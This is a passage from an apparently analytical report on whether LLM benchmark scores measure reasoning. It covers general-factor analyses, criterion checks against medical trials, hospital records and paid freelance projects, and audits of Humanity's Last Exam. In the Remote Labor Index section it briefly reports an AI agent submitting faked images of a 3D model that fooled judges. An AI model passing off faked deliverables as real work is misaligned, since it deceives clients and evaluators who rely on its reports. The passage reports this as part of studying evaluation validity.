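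*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, using the 96 model configurations that had been tested on all of them. One model at two effort settings counts as two configurations.

| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the main factor | Share after removing the trend over time |
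|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Up to 39 | About 50% | Not tested |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | Not tested |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |

These results are not independent, since Zhu's data and the data for the 156 models come from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis. The percentages are also not strictly comparable, because Zhu's are shares of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, while the others are shares of all variation. The main factor also looks larger when the benchmarks are few and similar. Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, while Ilić found one. *ADELE technical blog* attributes this disagreement partly to test batteries that cover too few aspects of intelligence.

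The general factor is more than a trend over time, because it remained dominant when Zhu and Krakauer each removed that trend. In Zhu's analysis, removing the trend lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7.

A single factor is still only an approximation. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work in turn and predicted models' scores on it from their scores on the rest. A single average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. The three factors had this small advantage with the methods that fitted best, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees. Zhu recommends that anyone introducing a benchmark check whether it separates from the general factor once the time trend is removed, and whether several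 factors predict its scores better than a single average.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with one general factor and one for each benchmark. General capability rose strongly with model size. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, also rose with size, but those specific to GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, both meant to test difficult reasoning, hardly did. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, instead depended mostly on how developers had tuned a model after its main training, which makes instruction following a good choice for discriminant evidence.

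Some of their more flexible structures still fit well after they assigned questions to benchmarks at random. A benchmark's name is therefore an incomplete guide to what its questions have in common.

### Separating size from capability

If a general factor mostly reflects size, a developer could mistake a large model for one that reasons well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, tries to separate size from reasoning ability. It uses scores from 4,395 models with downloadable weights on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them.

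Kearns combined two existing methods. A factor model treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved capabilities, plus an error particular to the task, but it ignores size. Scaling laws predict performance from size or from the computation used in training. A recent variant, the observational scaling law, first condenses benchmark scores into a few components and makes predictions from those, but it leaves no room for errors particular to one task. In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores:

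capability = w × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (weight × capability) + task error

Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and w measures how strongly size affects the capability. The remainder accounts for differences in capability between models of equal size. The transformation accounts for guessing and for scores' tendency to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off.

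The average correlation between the 19 tasks was .64. It was still .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, so size explained only some of the agreement.

Kearns then compared versions of the factor model with and without size. An ordinary version, without size or the transformation, produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The structured model spread this variation over several factors, and Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size. The version with the transformation but without size suggests a different explanation.

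| Version | Largest factor | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation, no size | 72% | 16% |
| Transformation, no size | 41% | 37% |
| Transformation and size | 41% | 36% |

The dominant factor broke up when Kearns transformed the scores, and including size in the model then changed almost nothing. The factor may have been dominant because the ordinary model fitted straight lines to curved relationships. Including size still improved the model on measures that balance fit against complexity, though the version without size had the better fit overall.

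The comparison with scaling laws is also inconclusive. Kearns left out one task at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and predicted the highest 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the observational scaling law and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model beat the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not significant (p = .64), and about 70% of the advantage came from one task, Temporal Sequences.

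Kearns describes one factor as covering simple counting and parsing, a second as covering logical steps and intuitions about meaning, and a third as covering long sequences of steps. Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before. The factors could be three capabilities, or easy, medium and hard versions of one. All 19 tasks are multiple choice, so the study cannot separate the effect of a shared ability from that of a shared format.

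### Problems special to AI models

Factor analysis was designed for samples of people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that it needs a sample from a population of test takers, and that this population is hard even to define for language models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that models do not meet the assumptions of factor analysis. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the models in use change far faster than human abilities do.

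A sample of thousands of models may also include only a few independent ones, because many entries on public leaderboards are modified or merged copies of a small number of base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. Suppose that 100 models show a correlation of .60. If they are independent, the 95% interval runs from .46 to .71. If they are ten near-identical copies of each of ten models, there are only ten independent observations, and the interval runs from −.05 to .89. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models instead of individual ones.

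The choice of models can also change the result. *BenchScope* (2026) calculates how many independent dimensions a benchmark has, but warns that this number depends on which models took it and is an upper limit on what the benchmark covers, not a count of abilities. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. A very wide range of models therefore makes correlations look higher than they would be among the models a buyer is choosing between, which is the reverse of range restriction. A developer should repeat the comparison with models released within a few months of each other.

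Developers can also create correlations between benchmark scores that people's test scores would not show. Most models train on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model with better data may improve at law, chemistry and logic together. Companies know which benchmarks customers look at, and can work on all of them at once. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves everything, from a "contingent" world, where the abilities are unrelated but developers pay to improve each of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

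The same uncertainty applies to what a factor is. A factor found across models describes how models differ from each other, and need not correspond to anything inside a single model. Across cars, for example, top speed correlates with the quality of the sound system because expensive cars tend to be better in both respects. No single component of a car is responsible for both, and a better stereo would not make the car faster. Krakauer similarly distinguishes general intelligence as a statistical summary of test scores from general intelligence as a cause of them.

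Researchers could investigate this by training one copy of a model on new logic puzzles and another on the same amount of trivia, then testing both on the contract deductions. If only the copy trained on puzzles improved, the two kinds of task would have something in common inside that model. Hardy and colleagues found a hint that abilities can move in opposite directions. Models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on IFEval than their general capability predicted, but lower on MuSR, a test of looser, "soft" reasoning. Because these were existing models that differed in many ways, the tuning may not have caused these results.

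### The case for a network of expected relations

A developer needs some basis for predicting which correlations should be high. Freiesleben argues that the best basis is a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl proposed, drawn up before anyone writes the benchmark. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People who hear that a model "reasons" expect it to have related abilities too, as a person would.
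2. A claim to measure reasoning therefore needs an account of what reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities.
3. Borsboom's causal account requires an internal attribute that nobody has yet identified in a language model.
4. Kane's approach tests the inferences people draw from a score, but it needs a definition of the ability to start from. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually require a network.
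5. A network supplies the definition, and researchers can test it with benchmark scores.

The developer would first check that two independently written benchmarks for the same narrow task, such as solving syllogisms, agree closely. The developer would then check the combined reasoning score across the models on a leaderboard. In Freiesleben's example, this score should correlate with working memory but be independent of emotional intelligence.

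Defenders of the causal account can reject the third step by saying that if no such attribute exists, researchers should stop claiming to measure it. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict, because words such as "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. Defenders could also identify the capability with the behaviour itself, but Freiesleben replies that one behaviour doesn't cause another, so this version would also rely on correlations.

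Borsboom's better objection is to the fifth step. He and his colleagues doubt that a network can pick out most psychological terms unambiguously, because different attributes could occupy the same place in it. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks have been too simple, and that AI researchers can build richer ones. So far the results favour Borsboom, since Desai and colleagues had dozens of benchmarks and still could not separate reasoning from knowledge. When nearly all correlations are positive and high, reasoning, knowledge and the developer's effort can all occupy the same place in the network.

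A general factor makes some of the network's predictions hard to interpret, although it does not refute the approach, since the human theory that Freiesleben starts from also includes one. If a reasoning score correlated .70 with emotional intelligence, the benchmark might be poor, or developers might have improved both abilities at once. Adding more benchmarks would not settle this. The network would need to include predictions about what happens when someone trains only one ability. Testing them would also provide some of the causal evidence that Borsboom asks for.

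A strong argument for Kane's approach is that many claims do not need a network. A developer who says only that a model solves new ordering puzzles can test that claim with new ordering puzzles. Freiesleben accepts that the two accounts can complement each other, with a network defining the ability and Kane's method testing what people do with the score. The developer needs a network when the claim uses a word like "reasoning" that covers abilities the benchmark does not test.

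## Checking whether scores predict performance outside the test

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate because models answer all of them in the same way, for example by recalling facts. To find out whether a benchmark's scores predict performance on work that people need done, a developer has to compare them with a criterion, which is an outcome outside the test.

### Choosing a criterion

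To check whether scores on the 400 ordering puzzles, which are supposed to measure deduction, predict performance outside the test, the developer could have each model do the work the conference organizer has in mind and draw up timetables for 50 real conferences. The outcome would be the share of timetables that meet all the speakers' conditions.

A good criterion requires the kind of reasoning named in the claim, can be scored without relying on the benchmark or the model being tested, and is not another version of the same test. Many plausible criteria fail at least one of these conditions.

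| Possible criterion | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Another 400 puzzles by the same writers | A shortcut that works on the first set will work on the second. |
| Ratings of the conference by people who attended | The ratings depend more on the speakers than on the timetable. |
| Timetables graded by the model that produced them | The model may overlook its own mistakes. |
| Timetables checked by staff who don't know which model produced each one | A model may fail because it misread a speaker's email, not because it deduced badly. |

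The last option is the best of the four, though its difficulty is hard to avoid. The developer could rewrite the emails as short numbered conditions, but then the timetables would start to resemble the puzzles. A correlation between a test and a criterion proves less when the two are more alike. Some MCAT studies had this problem because their outcome was another written examination.

The outcome must also be reliable. If staff often disagree about whether a timetable is acceptable, and their judgments have a reliability of only .64, even a perfect measure of the right ability would correlate with those judgments at no more than √.64 = .80.

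### Fixing the predictions in advance

A developer who already has the results of 20 models can try several outcomes and formulas and report whichever fits best. Predicting the results of models that nobody has tested yet prevents this:

1. Fix the benchmark, the outcome and the test conditions.
2. Use existing models to fit a formula that turns a benchmark score into a predicted outcome.
3. Publish the formula, along with a rival formula that does not use the benchmark and the size of error that would count as failure.
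4. When new models come out, run them on the benchmark and publish the predictions.
5. Measure the outcome and compare the errors of the two formulas.

Suppose the formula for the puzzles is 1.5 × score − 70, and the rival formula uses a general capability score. The table gives invented results, as percentages, for four new models.

| Model | Puzzle score | Timetables predicted from puzzles | Timetables predicted from general score | Acceptable timetables |
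|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 55 | 58 |
| B | 84 | 56 | 55 | 52 |
| C | 90 | 65 | 66 | 70 |
| D | 94 | 71 | 64 | 62 |

The predictions from the puzzles are wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for the predictions from the general score, so the organizer would do better to ignore the puzzles.

Forecasters have published similar predictions about AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon on software tasks was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted what it would be at the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra (2026) considered this forecast much too conservative in *I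 underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

That estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. The interval covers almost every result from no progress to far above the forecast, so the measurement could hardly have proved Cotra wrong. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported up to 27 hours for public models, close to the January median. But METR had added new and harder tasks by then, so this does not confirm the forecast either. A developer needs an outcome that stays the same throughout the study and is hard enough to distinguish the models expected by the study's end.

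### A trial with members of the public

Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether benchmark scores predict outcomes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run from Oxford with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios about someone with symptoms, then named the conditions that might be relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

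The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and mostly used internet searches. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the best course of action when given the full scenario |
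|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models did alone. Fewer than 34.5% of them named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the best course of action. The control group chose the best course of action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the participants who used the models named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

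Information was lost both in what participants told the models and in what they took from the replies. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants were not much better at picking out the correct ones. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

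To see whether a benchmark would have predicted these results, the researchers scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, the examination questions that Bedi and colleagues altered. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the models scored higher on MedQA than participants did at naming conditions. MedQA could still have been a good predictor if higher scores had gone with higher success rates among participants, but the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a MedQA score above 80% went with a success rate below 20%.

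Some of the MedQA scores were very imprecise, however. Only 10 questions concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage and 6 concerned tinnitus. With 10 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points (√(.8 × .2 / 10) ≈ .13), and such imprecision would weaken any correlation. Three models are also too few to show whether MedQA predicts which models help people most, so the comparison mainly shows whether it predicts which conditions cause trouble.

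A more realistic test did not predict the results well either. The researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but not in the same scenarios as real participants. Their scores for choosing a course of action were weakly related to those of real participants. With GPT-4o as the adviser, for example, real participants did about 3 points better in scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better.

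The trial is strong evidence against the claim that a model with a high MedQA score will help the public assess their symptoms. It is weaker evidence about clinical reasoning, because a model that reasons well can still fail if the patient leaves out a symptom or ignores its advice. But finding out what is wrong arguably includes asking for missing information, which was the first step in ACT's 1973 definition of problem solving. On that definition, the conversations tested a part of problem solving that examination questions leave out. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only another trial with real users could show whether they help more.

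### Comparing examination questions with hospital records

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should check medical benchmarks against clinical records before anyone uses them to judge models. To show that this is possible, they matched each MedQA question to ten patients at a large academic medical centre. For example, if the answer was a drug, they looked for doctors' notes that included that drug in the assessment and plan. They then tested whether models could reach the same decisions as the doctors.

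The first three columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last is calculated from them. Llama 3 answered 54% of the MedQA questions correctly and got 56% of the matching cases right, so those correct answers make up .54 × .56 = .30 of all cases. It got .48 of all cases right, so the remaining .18 came from the 46% of questions it had answered wrongly. It therefore got .18 / .46 = .39 of the cases matching those questions right.

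| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases after a right MedQA answer | Hospital cases after a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | .54 | .48 | .56 | .39 |
| GPT-4 | .71 | .28 | .29 | .26 |
| Chimera Llama | .60 | .45 | .48 | .41 |
| Biomerge | .57 | .36 | .49 | .19 |
| Orpomed | .49 | .24 | .38 | .11 |
| JSL MedLlama | .61 | .37 | .49 | .18 |
| PMY MedLlama | .75 | .36 | .45 | .09 |

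Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the first two columns as modest, but it is −.06, which is practically zero. GPT-4 lowers the correlation because it often gave no answer to the real notes, but even without GPT-4 it is only .18. With seven models, the 95% interval for −.06 runs from −.78 to .72, so the data are compatible with MedQA being a good predictor, a useless one or a misleading one.

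Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a right answer on MedQA is little evidence of how a model will do on similar patients, because the third column is not much higher than the second. But the second column includes the cases in the third, so comparing the last two columns is more informative. For four of the seven models, they differ by about 30 percentage points. MedQA therefore seems to predict which cases a given model will get right much better than it predicts which model will do best. This may be partly because common diseases are easy both in examinations and in hospital notes.

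The hospital cases meet two of the conditions for a criterion quite well, since they call for clinical judgment and are not another examination. The scoring is more doubtful because it treats the doctor's decision as the right answer. Two patients who received the same drug may also have needed it for different reasons, and Alaa and colleagues accept that matching by answer may not be the best way to find similar cases.

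They propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validation results, so that no patient data leave the hospital. Developers could then choose benchmarks whose scores had predicted performance in hospitals like the ones they wanted to serve. A hospital choosing a model would do better to skip the benchmark and test models directly on its records. But most researchers have no access to such records and need some way of knowing which public tests to trust.

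### Paid freelance work

A broader criterion is whether AI systems can do work that people have paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

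| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |

The July figures come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They show rapid progress in doing complete projects, but they do not show that any particular reasoning benchmark is valid. That would require the benchmark's scores to predict which systems do well. A developer could have claimed some support for the puzzle benchmark if its scores, published before November, had put Fable 5.2 far ahead of the other two models, with those two roughly tied.

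In October 2025 no benchmark could have passed such a test. The best of the six agents completed about 6 projects and the worst about 2, so the differences between them were mostly due to chance. The judges agreed on 94.4% of their decisions, but nearly everything failed, and judges who each passed a random 3% of the work would have agreed on .97² + .03² = 94.2% of it. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked everything the judges had passed, which is a better safeguard against false successes.

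The projects require many skills besides reasoning. In the original study, 17.6% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 45.6% were of poor quality. One common fault was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A model might deduce perfectly and still be unable to check how a building looks in three dimensions. The developer of a deduction benchmark should decide in advance which projects depend on deduction and use only those.

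Human judges are expensive, but an attempt to replace them with AI shows why independent scoring matters. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, tuned AI judges on older models and then used them to score new ones. According to 新智元, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, although they ranked the models roughly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself.

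The conditions also changed between rounds. By July the agents worked in a loop with a second agent that criticized each draft, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project while the others had $50. A benchmark score for the model alone cannot predict the effect of a larger budget, so a validation study would have to hold such conditions constant or include them in its formula.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

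METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks that a program can score. Kinniment and colleagues found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks. Models did worse when METR tested judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. To interpret that last finding fully, one would also need to know how often METR's staff find a colleague's design useful.

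In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the exercise as models improve. The gap probably exists because developers train models by rewarding right answers, which is much easier when a program can recognize them. Epoch AI likewise found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up in other work.

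A benchmark with one correct answer per question may predict success at programming very well because developers have trained models on both kinds of task in the same way. That correlation would not support a claim about reasoning in general, which includes tasks such as deciding which research question is worth asking. A developer who wants to make the broader claim needs to compare scores with at least one criterion that experts judge, even though experts judge less consistently than a program does.

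Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index. Because every model failed, the result can't show whether the index predicts differences in performance on these tasks. Grading the work from 0 to 10, instead of pass or fail, might reveal such differences.

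*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with work more directly. Naam used scores on Epoch's index to estimate the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as a figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as one from inside Google. A benchmark that is wrong by a constant factor can still rank models correctly, and dividing by that factor would correct its predictions. A fixed correction would not have worked here, because Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the estimates did. Critics have replied that the index may be the wrong one to use and that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are.

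### Mathematical problems as outside evidence

New mathematics, such as the solution to the unit distance problem, comes closest to an ideal criterion for deduction. A proof requires long chains of inference, no model can have memorized the solution to an unsolved problem, and a computer can check each step. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, although that proof was already known.

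These results leave little doubt that AI systems can find difficult proofs, and anyone who defines reasoning by its results has good grounds for saying that the systems reason. But the results don't show that a given benchmark measures this ability. Suppose three models that have solved open problems all score above 95% on the ordering puzzles. If nine other models also score above 95% but have solved no open problems despite having the same opportunity, the puzzle scores don't predict which models will solve them.

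Announcements are hard to use for this check because companies publicize successes and seldom list the problems their models failed to solve. The number of attempts also matters. If a single attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly find one (1 − .999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 99.995%), and a proof checker can identify it. The same model would score near zero on problems of that difficulty if a benchmark allowed only one attempt per question.

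A proper test would start with a published list of, say, 30 unsolved problems of varying difficulty. Several models would get the same number of attempts at each problem, and the developer would use their benchmark scores to predict how many each would solve. Such a study would be expensive, and most of the problems might remain unsolved.

### Incremental validity

A benchmark can predict an outcome well and still be of no use to someone who already has a general capability score. Incremental validity is the improvement it brings to the prediction. Let b be the benchmark's correlation with the outcome, g the general score's correlation with the outcome, and c the correlation between the two scores. The share of variation in the outcome that both explain together is

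(b² + g² − 2bgc) / (1 − c²)

Suppose that the ordering puzzles correlate .80 with the share of acceptable timetables, the general score correlates .85 with it, and the two scores correlate .90 with each other. The general score alone explains .85² = 72.3% of the variation. Together they explain

(.64 + .7225 − 1.224) / (1 − .81) = .1385 / .19 = 72.9%

The puzzles alone explain 64% of the variation, but adding them to the general score explains only about 0.6 percentage points more. By comparison, the 2015 MCAT added about 15 percentage points to what college grades explained.

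The result depends heavily on the correlation between the two scores. If it were .60 instead of .90, the formula would give .5465 / .64 = 85.4%, and the puzzles would add about 13 points. A benchmark that measures something the general score misses can therefore be worth having even if it is the weaker predictor.

The puzzles may measure deduction even if the gain or the partial correlation is small, because the general score may already reflect deduction. The organizer may still prefer the puzzles if they are cheaper to run than the dozens of benchmarks behind a general index.

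### Saturated scores and small numbers of models

A benchmark cannot predict much when nearly every model gets nearly every item right, even if it measures the right ability. Suppose the newest models score between 94% and 98% on the 400 puzzles. A score of 96% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point (√(.96 × .04 / 400) = .0098). If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 1 point, half of the observed variance is chance and the reliability is .50. The scores could then correlate with any outcome at most √.50 = .71. The developer could write harder puzzles, with 12 talks instead of four to eight, but would have to validate the new set separately.

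The other common weakness is having too few models. With eight models, a correlation of .80 has a 95% interval from .22 to .96. With 30, the interval is .62 to .90, provided the models are independent rather than variants of a few originals. Detecting small gains takes even more models. In the example above, an increase from 72.3% to 72.9% would not be statistically significant with fewer than about 167.

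Formulas with several predictors also look more accurate than they are when fitted to small samples. In a sample of n models, two predictors unrelated to the outcome will explain, by chance, an average of 2 / (n − 1) of its variation. With seven models, that is a third. This is another reason to judge a formula on models that were not used to fit it.

Testing each model on 500 conferences instead of 50 would make each model's outcome more precise, but the number of models would stay the same. The developer can add models only by repeating the study as new ones come out, and each new generation is likely to score closer to 100% on the puzzles.

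## Deciding what a score may be said to show: Humanity's Last Exam as an example

A developer who runs these checks will usually get mixed results. For example, the answer key may be sound and the model may do equally well on new questions, but nobody knows how it reaches its answers. The developer then has to decide how much to claim. The table lists four common claims, from weakest to strongest.

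| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model did well on these items | A sound answer key, the test conditions and a margin of error | The key is wrong for many items, or another model answered some of them |
| It would do well on similar items | Scores on unpublished items of the same kind | A clear drop on those items |
| It has the named reasoning ability | The above, plus evidence that the items require the ability and that recall and shortcuts do not explain the scores | The model does nearly as well with the question hidden, or fails once an edit removes a shortcut |
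| It will reason well in other work | The above, plus successful predictions of results in that work | High-scoring models do no better in that work than low-scoring ones |

The last claim depends on the one before it only because it contains the word "reason". Someone who only wants to forecast how well a model will do certain work can check the score's predictions without first showing that it measures reasoning, as a school could forecast pupils' reading ability from their foot length. The third claim also needs response-process evidence if the developer defines reasoning by its process rather than its results.

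### What the makers of Humanity's Last Exam claimed

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), when the best models already scored above 90% on MMLU. A later version of the paper appeared in Nature as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

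The Nature paper makes fairly modest claims. It interprets a high score as a sign of expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions, which have definite, easily checked answers. It calls HLE a measure of "technical knowledge and reasoning" and says that the mathematics problems aim to test deep reasoning. It also warns that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently, because HLE consists of structured problems. The paper's claims are therefore close to the second row of the table, with some of the third, and it explicitly disclaims much of the fourth.

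Other descriptions go further. Summer Yue, Scale AI's research director, said in a company announcement that the test required "precise, multi-step logical reasoning". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of results for individual questions, lists the exam under "reasoning". People who read only these descriptions will take an HLE score as a measure of reasoning.

### Writing and filtering the questions

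Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes. Each question had to have one clear answer that a quick internet search would not find. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, but the rules also allowed questions about very specific facts, including trivia and local customs.

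The published example questions differ widely. One describes a small bone near a hummingbird's tail and asks how many paired tendons it supports, which nobody could deduce without knowing the anatomy.

The other concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. In effect, two counters sit at the two ends of a line. At each step, one counter, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour of the point where the other one sits. The question asks for which class of graphs this process always settles into a single pattern with every position equally likely. It can be answered as follows:

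1. If a graph's points form two groups and every line runs from one group to the other, each counter stays in its own group forever. The process can then never reach half of the positions.
2. If a graph has separate parts, the counters can't cross between them.
3. Four of the five options include graphs with one of these faults, so the answer is the remaining option, "connected non-bipartite graphs".

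This takes real deduction, although the options let a solver skip the proof that every position is equally likely.

Before experts reviewed a question, contributors had to try it on up to six models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if no more than one model answered it correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

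The filter made HLE hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. If the key was wrong in 3% of the 70,000 attempts, nearly all of those 2,100 questions would pass the filter and make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Expert reviewers could still have caught these errors, but the organizers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full.

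### Audits of the answer key

Several groups have since looked for errors.

| Audit | Questions examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HLE's makers | A sample of 200 | Experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of answers |
| FutureHouse, a research organization | Biology and chemistry | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| HLE's makers, in a later check | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with about 18% |
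| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The FutureHouse figure comes from The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's makers attribute much of the gap between 29% and their own 18% to the number of reviewers. Their figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as wrong. They say other reviewers sometimes knew of an old paper that confirmed the answer. That is a good reason to use several reviewers, though the makers also have an interest in a low figure.

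Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that makes the Qwen models. Some of their 1,143 revisions corrected the wording of a question or the explanation that came with the answer, rather than the answer itself. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the whole improvement came from those questions, they would make up roughly a quarter of the exam (8.5 / 35 = .24).

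This estimate is rough and may be too high. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair faulty questions, which may have moved the answer key towards the answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

These error rates change what a high score means. If 15.4% of the key's answers are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly will score about 85%. If a quarter are wrong, the same person will score about 75%, barely above the 74.2% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2. In that case, the model would either be answering nearly every question correctly or reproducing some of the key's mistakes. To find out which, one could count how often it gives the original wrong answer to the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected.

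### HLE-Diamond

HLE's makers have also produced their own refined version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the full exam with HLE-Diamond in its index of model capabilities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, 500 of the questions test reasoning and 500 test knowledge, and each model answers them once, without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 71%.

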